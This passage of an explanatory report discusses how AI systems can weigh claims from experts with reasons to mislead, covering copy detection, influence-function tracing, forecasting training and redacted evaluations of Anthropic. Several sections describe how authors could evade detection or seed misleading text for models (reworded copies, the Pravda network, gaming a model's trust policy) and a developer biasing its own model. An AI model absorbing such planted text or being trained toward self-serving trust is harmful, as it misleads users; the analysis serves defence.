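Comparing an article with others can help a reader who can't judge it alone, but only if the articles don't all come from the same source. Truth discovery is one approach to this problem from computer science. A program first treats the most common answer to each question as true. It then rates each source by how often its answers match those, recounts the answers with more weight for higher-rated sources, and repeats these steps until the ratings stop changing.

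Copying can defeat this procedure. If nine websites copy the fund manager's article, her claims win the first vote, and the program rates all ten sources as reliable. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published a solution that treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying. Independent sources often agree when they are right, because there is only one true answer, but they seldom make the same mistake.

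Suppose each of two sources is right about 80% of facts, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong versions. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong version 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.4% of the time. If one copies 80% of its facts from the other, this happens about 16% of the time. A shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct version multiplies them by only 1.2. Two shared mistakes multiply the odds by about 1,600. A program can then give the probable copy less weight.

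This works best for facts with many possible wrong versions, such as dates and sales figures. An article's conclusion often has only one wrong version, for example that a failing company is sound. Independent sources would then share a mistake 4% of the time, and a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by only about four. The program also has to identify which answers are wrong. If most sources repeat the same false story, it may treat that story as true and lower the rating of the one author who contradicts it.

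An author who understands the method could give each copy different minor errors, or include only true details. She could also have a language model reword the copies, which would hide them from programs that compare wording, such as the one Metales and colleagues tested. Reworded copies would still share mistakes if they kept the same false figures, so checking for both shared mistakes and similar wording should catch more copying than either check alone.

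A deceiver can also choose a subject that is hard to check. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study which found that people who write fake stock articles tend to choose companies with complicated accounts and few published forecasts. Readers have less to compare an article with when it covers such a company.

### Tracing an answer to training text

When a model has given a false answer, a developer can look for the text it learned the answer from. The simplest way is to search the training corpus for passages that match the answer word for word. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this in seconds across trillions of tokens. Its index takes up about seven bytes per token, so indexing Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token mix would need roughly 41 terabytes. A company or a university can afford that much storage, but outsiders can't search a corpus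 that its developer keeps secret.

A matching passage may not have caused the answer, and the text that did cause it may not match. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, fewer than half of the false answers repeated the number in the misleading posts. Influence functions avoid this problem by estimating how much the answer's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training:

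influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is the direction of weight change that makes a text more probable, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. A document has a large influence on an answer when learning the document would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

Calculating g for every document would take about as much computing as pretraining. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, but they used approximations and narrowed down the documents with a keyword search, which can miss the document that influenced the answer. In their larger models, the most influential texts were often related to the answer by theme rather than by wording, so the method would help find reworded versions of the fund manager's article.

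An expert could make her misleading article harder to trace by publishing many versions, each with only a small influence on a model's answer. Even if a developer found the article, tracing would show only that it had affected the model. The developer would still have to check the article's claims and its author to learn whether it was misleading.

### Falsehood, intent and omission

An article can be false without being deceptive. Suppose 5% of articles are lies that later prove false, and a quarter of the honest ones prove false because their authors were mistaken. By Bayes' rule, an article that proves false then has only a 17% chance of being a lie. Efe and colleagues similarly warn that a high risk score is not evidence of wrongdoing, since many companies correct their accounts because of ordinary errors. Larcker and Zakolyukina had to assume that the executives they studied knew their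 results were wrong.

A lie can also turn out to be nearly true. Kogan and colleagues imagine an author who predicts that earnings will rise by 1%, although the evidence suggests a fall. If good luck then raises earnings by 0.5%, her article will look fairly accurate. To show that she meant to mislead, an investigator needs evidence of what she believed when she wrote it. Pearson's undercover work, Blodget's emails and the Diplomacy players' labels for their own lies provided such evidence, but outsiders rarely get anything comparable.

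Misleading by selection is harder to detect than a lie, because every sentence may be true. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from companies' reports and the SEC's later findings about them. In one kind of case, a company credits its growth to customer demand but omits that it recorded sales too early. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families struggled with the test as a whole. In the part about misleading narratives, a model is given only the company's own text, and the evidence of what was left out is in later documents, so the model could flag a passage as suspicious but couldn't confirm the omission.

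Models also notice missing items less often than wrong ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked three Qwen models to correct lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. They caught 71–86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but restored only 10–38% of the right answers the researchers had removed. The model that restored 38% also added an average of more than five unsupported answers to each list that had nothing missing. This task is very different from reading market commentary, but a reader looking for omissions must also think of something that isn't on the page.

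A reader can sometimes detect an omission by comparing many texts. Suppose 5% of surveys of drug companies are misleading and never discuss the company's main drug, while 90% of honest surveys do. A survey that leaves the drug out then has a 34% chance of being misleading. That is a reason to investigate, though it is still more likely that an honest author ran out of space. Moriuchi and Ladd made a similar comparison between China's vulnerability database and the American one, and found that China's was slow to publish some dangerous flaws the American one had already listed. They could not have detected the delay this way if neither database had published those flaws.

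## How should an AI system form beliefs where experts have reasons to mislead?

An AI system usually has to answer before anyone can tell whether an article is misleading. Suppose a user asks about shares in the small drug company, and a search finds only an enthusiastic report by a fund manager who may own the stock. The system could believe the report, give it less weight, conclude the opposite, or set it aside and look for evidence the manager doesn't control.

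### Four policies for one report

Suppose half of all such shares are good. The user makes $100 by buying a good share and loses $100 by buying a bad one. Betting against a share has the opposite result. How often the praised shares are good depends on the author:

- If she has no position, they are good 90% of the time.
- If she praises whatever she owns, they are good 50% of the time.
- If she is getting rid of shares that she thinks are bad, they are good 10% of the time.

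A user who discounts the report buys half as many shares. Under the last policy, the system ignores the report and spends $10 checking trial records, which indicate the correct trade 80% of the time. The user then buys or bets against the share based on those records. The table shows the average result per report.

| Policy | Author has no position | Author praises whatever she owns | Author is selling bad shares |
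|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | +$80 | $0 | −$80 |
| Discount | +$40 | $0 | −$40 |
| Invert | −$80 | $0 | +$80 |
| Set aside and check | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |

The system rarely knows which kind of author it is reading. If 70 of every 100 such reports come from authors with no position, 20 from authors who praise whatever they own and 10 from authors selling bad shares, a user who believes the report earns $48 on average and one who checks it earns $50. If authors selling bad shares write 30 of the reports and those with no position write 50, believing earns only $16, while checking still earns $50. But the return from checking depends on how accurate the other evidence is. If the trial records were right only 75% of the time, checking would earn $40, and with the original mix of authors the user would do better to believe the report.

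Discounting looks poor here because it only makes gains and losses smaller. It is more useful when combined with other evidence. With the original mix of authors, the share is 74% likely to be good given the report alone, 92% if the trial records agree with the report, and 42% if they disagree. A cautious user could buy if the records agree and stay out if they don't.

Inverting expert claims, or believing the opposite of what they say, fails whenever most authors are honest. A manager who expects readers to invert her report can also mislead them with the truth, as Kongming did. Inverting works only for questions with two possible answers. If she falsely writes that regulators will approve the drug in March, the opposite could mean approval in any other month or no approval at all.

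Checking a claim fails when there is no other evidence, or when the other evidence also comes from the claim's author. Nine websites that copied the author's report would look like nine confirmations. If the system finds no independent evidence, it should say that it can't tell whether the claim is true. Models in earlier tests seldom did this.

### Choosing between experts

Philosophers have studied a human version of this problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past records.

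An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about. Goldman argues that a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Distortion may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor research mainly on their more promising drugs. An AI system that ignored every company-sponsored report would also miss the unfavourable ones, which deserve particular attention because they go against the sponsor's interest.

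Agreement from other experts is worth less than it seems. Suppose an analyst reads the fund manager's report and endorses it. Her endorsement adds support only if

P(analyst agrees | manager's claim is true) > P(analyst agrees | manager's claim is false)

where both probabilities assume that the manager has made the claim. An analyst who endorses 40% of the manager's claims, whether or not they are true, adds nothing, even though she rejects most of them. One who endorses 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones multiplies the odds by four. Counting experts therefore helps only if they could have caught one another's mistakes.

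An argument can be sound whatever its author's motives. A reader who can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion doesn't need to trust the author. Goldman contrasts this with judging experts by how well they argue, for instance by whether only one of them answers every objection. Arguing well can be a sign of expertise, but he warns that a practised debater can seem better informed than she is.

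A dispute about AI forecasting is one example. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, has an interest in defending them, but the objection's premise is easy to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation. A system should accept the objection without concluding that superforecasters are still ahead, because an old comparison doesn't show that either. *AI forecasting in 2026* separately reports that professionals still led individual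 bots on another leaderboard.

Comparing experts' interests doesn't help when every expert might have one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should think when they can't tell which experts are biased, and suggests that this may be the usual situation. Most people can't settle the question themselves either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to do so extremely unpromising, because experts have much more training. An AI system may be better able to do this than a layperson, since it can read hundreds of pages of trial documents in minutes, but only if those documents are public.

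Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, because claims that only experts can judge today often become easy to check later. Ordinary people can't tell now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Developers can train models on the same principle.

### Training on what happened

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what the manager writes in her article praising a drug, while outcome-based training scores the model's forecast of whether the drug will win approval. If the model relies on her article and forecasts 80%, and the drug isn't approved, it gets a worse Brier score than if it had forecast 50%. Over many questions, it should learn to rely on articles like hers only as far as they predict results.

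Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates, searching only news articles that had appeared by then. On 230 later events, its favoured answer was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Many questions had more than two possible answers, so this version of the score runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771.)

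The researchers then gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better, so it had become better at turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles, so much of it came from better forecasting habits rather than better reading. Training also improved the model's search, but the articles it found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. Even after training, the model typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that market traders gave it, up from about half.

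Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions without showing it the market price. Its calibration improved: the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 18.5 percentage points to 12.8. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254 on the ordinary Brier scale, where lower is better, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those that market prices implied were nearly settled. Still, training had mostly reduced the model's overconfidence rather than increased its knowledge.

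The model also searched less after training, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, because the model stopped repeating searches that had found nothing. But a system that stops searching early may miss the one document that contradicts an author who has a reason to mislead.

Both studies measured the models' forecasts, but not whether the models had come to rely less on authors with a stake in the subject. Outcome-based training would probably make a model rely less on a type of source that is often wrong. It would be less effective against an author who is honest on small matters and lies on a few large ones, because it counts every question equally, however much money depends on the answer.

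Outcome-based training also requires questions whose answers become known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects questions each evening, looks for the answers the next evening, and discards any question whose answer it can't find. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration from similar training, which also depends on events that resolve clearly. Some questions, such as who carried out a cyberattack, may never be resolved clearly enough to use. Even a recorded outcome can come from a source with a stake in it, as when a company reports its own sales.

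### Corrections, labels and separate answers

Once someone has exposed a falsehood, a developer can rewrite the false claim to state the correction. The *Negation Neglect* experiments suggest that a model would learn far more from "the drug did not work" than from a warning above the original article. Rewriting corrects only known falsehoods, and it does little about misleading selection, where there may be no false sentence to rewrite. The new text is also no longer what the manager wrote, so the developer should keep the original as part of the manager's record.

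Recording the author, date, funder and disclosed holdings with each document preserves information that may be lost when web-extraction software strips out bylines and fine print. A model needs this information to discount an article sensibly, though earlier tests found that models often don't use such information when they have it. The labels would also leave out any holding that the author hides. Labelling websites would miss text that has moved elsewhere, such as the state media scripts found on ordinary Chinese web pages.

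An answer can also separate what experts said from what they did and what happened. For the drug company, a system might write that a fund manager called the shares undervalued in March, that her fund's next report showed it had sold most of its holding, and that the drug failed its trial in June. The system doesn't have to decide whether she lied, and the user can see why her praise deserves little weight. Before June, the answer would say the trial result was unknown. This works less well when her trades are private, and some users will read only the first sentence of the answer.

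### Knowledge that nobody published

None of these remedies can supply information that isn't public. Ye and colleagues compare a forecaster with an ideal one that has read everything published by a given date and drawn the right conclusions. Its expected error then has three parts:

expected error = uncertainty left by the public record + evidence not found + evidence misjudged

Training can reduce the last two parts but not the uncertainty left by the public record. Suppose everything published about the drug supports a 60% chance of approval, while the manager has private information that makes it 10%. If she is right, a perfect reader of the public record has an expected Brier score of 0.34, while hers is 0.09. Better judgement of public articles can't close that gap. A reader who notices that informed people have gone quiet can at most become less confident.

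AI companies also withhold knowledge from competitors. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors progress faster.

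An AI system asked how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research could separate what the company said, what it did and what outside reviewers found. In August, Anthropic's public report stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the speedup had passed a factor of two. Anthropic then gave METR extensive access but withheld much of the resulting evidence from the public. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from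 its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check these conclusions because they can't see the evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this problem and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. His explanation may well be true, but a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell from the public record whether any of these did. A model trained on METR's report could learn the conclusions and that evidence is missing, but not what that evidence was.

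### The price of suspicion, and who sets it

Distrusting people with a stake in a question means losing useful information, because they often know the most about it. In the worked case, discounting a report from an author with no position gives up $40, and inverting it turns an $80 gain into an $80 loss. The harness that protected models from malicious advisers had the same drawback.

Someone also has to decide who counts as an interested party. Fund managers hold shares, but academics have theories to defend and journalists have sources to please. A government could label its critics as interested parties and its own agencies as neutral. It would be safer to record facts that others can check, such as who paid for a report, and let readers judge. Even this would miss a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funding may habitually exaggerate their evidence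 to outsiders, in which case their agreement would be misleading even if none had a personal stake in a particular result.

Developers have their own interests, and a company could train its model to be sceptical of its critics and trusting of its own announcements. Users would find this hard to detect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unusual test of this problem, in which a Claude model reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. The review began by disclosing the conflict of interest and called the section it assessed candid and largely faithful. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

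This shows that a developer's model can criticise the developer, but not that it does so as often as it should. Anthropic trained the reviewer and published the review, so outsiders have the same difficulty as readers of company-sponsored drug research. They could learn more by giving the same documents to models from several companies, though those models might miss the same problems if they were trained on similar text.

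### Writing for models

As more people ask models instead of reading articles, influencing a model becomes more valuable. Suppose 2,000 people read the manager's article and 1% buy, so she gets 20 buyers. If a chatbot repeats her claim to 50,000 users and only 0.5% buy, she gets another 250. Her reputation may also suffer less if the answer doesn't name her, because users who lose money won't know whom to blame.

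There is already evidence that people write for machines. Andrew Left allegedly chose some of his words to attract trading programs, years before many people used chatbots. The Pravda network may be aimed mainly at chatbots, though researchers disagree about how well it works.

It is still conjecture that experts who write to mislead rivals now have language models in mind, or that more of them do as chatbots gain users. Neither Left nor the Pravda network shows such a trend. The incentive to reach readers through chatbots could also weaken if users who are often misled stop trusting the answers. Honest authors share this incentive, because they gain just as many readers when a model repeats what they write.

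Authors can also adapt to a popular model's policy. If the policy is to accept confident reports, they can write more of them. If it is to assume the opposite of what interested authors report, they can disclose an interest and write the reverse of what they want users to believe. If it is to look for confirmation, they can publish the same claim on several apparently unrelated sites. A model is therefore safer relying on evidence that is hard or risky to fake, such as sworn court testimony, audited accounts or the results of a trial the company had to register in advance.
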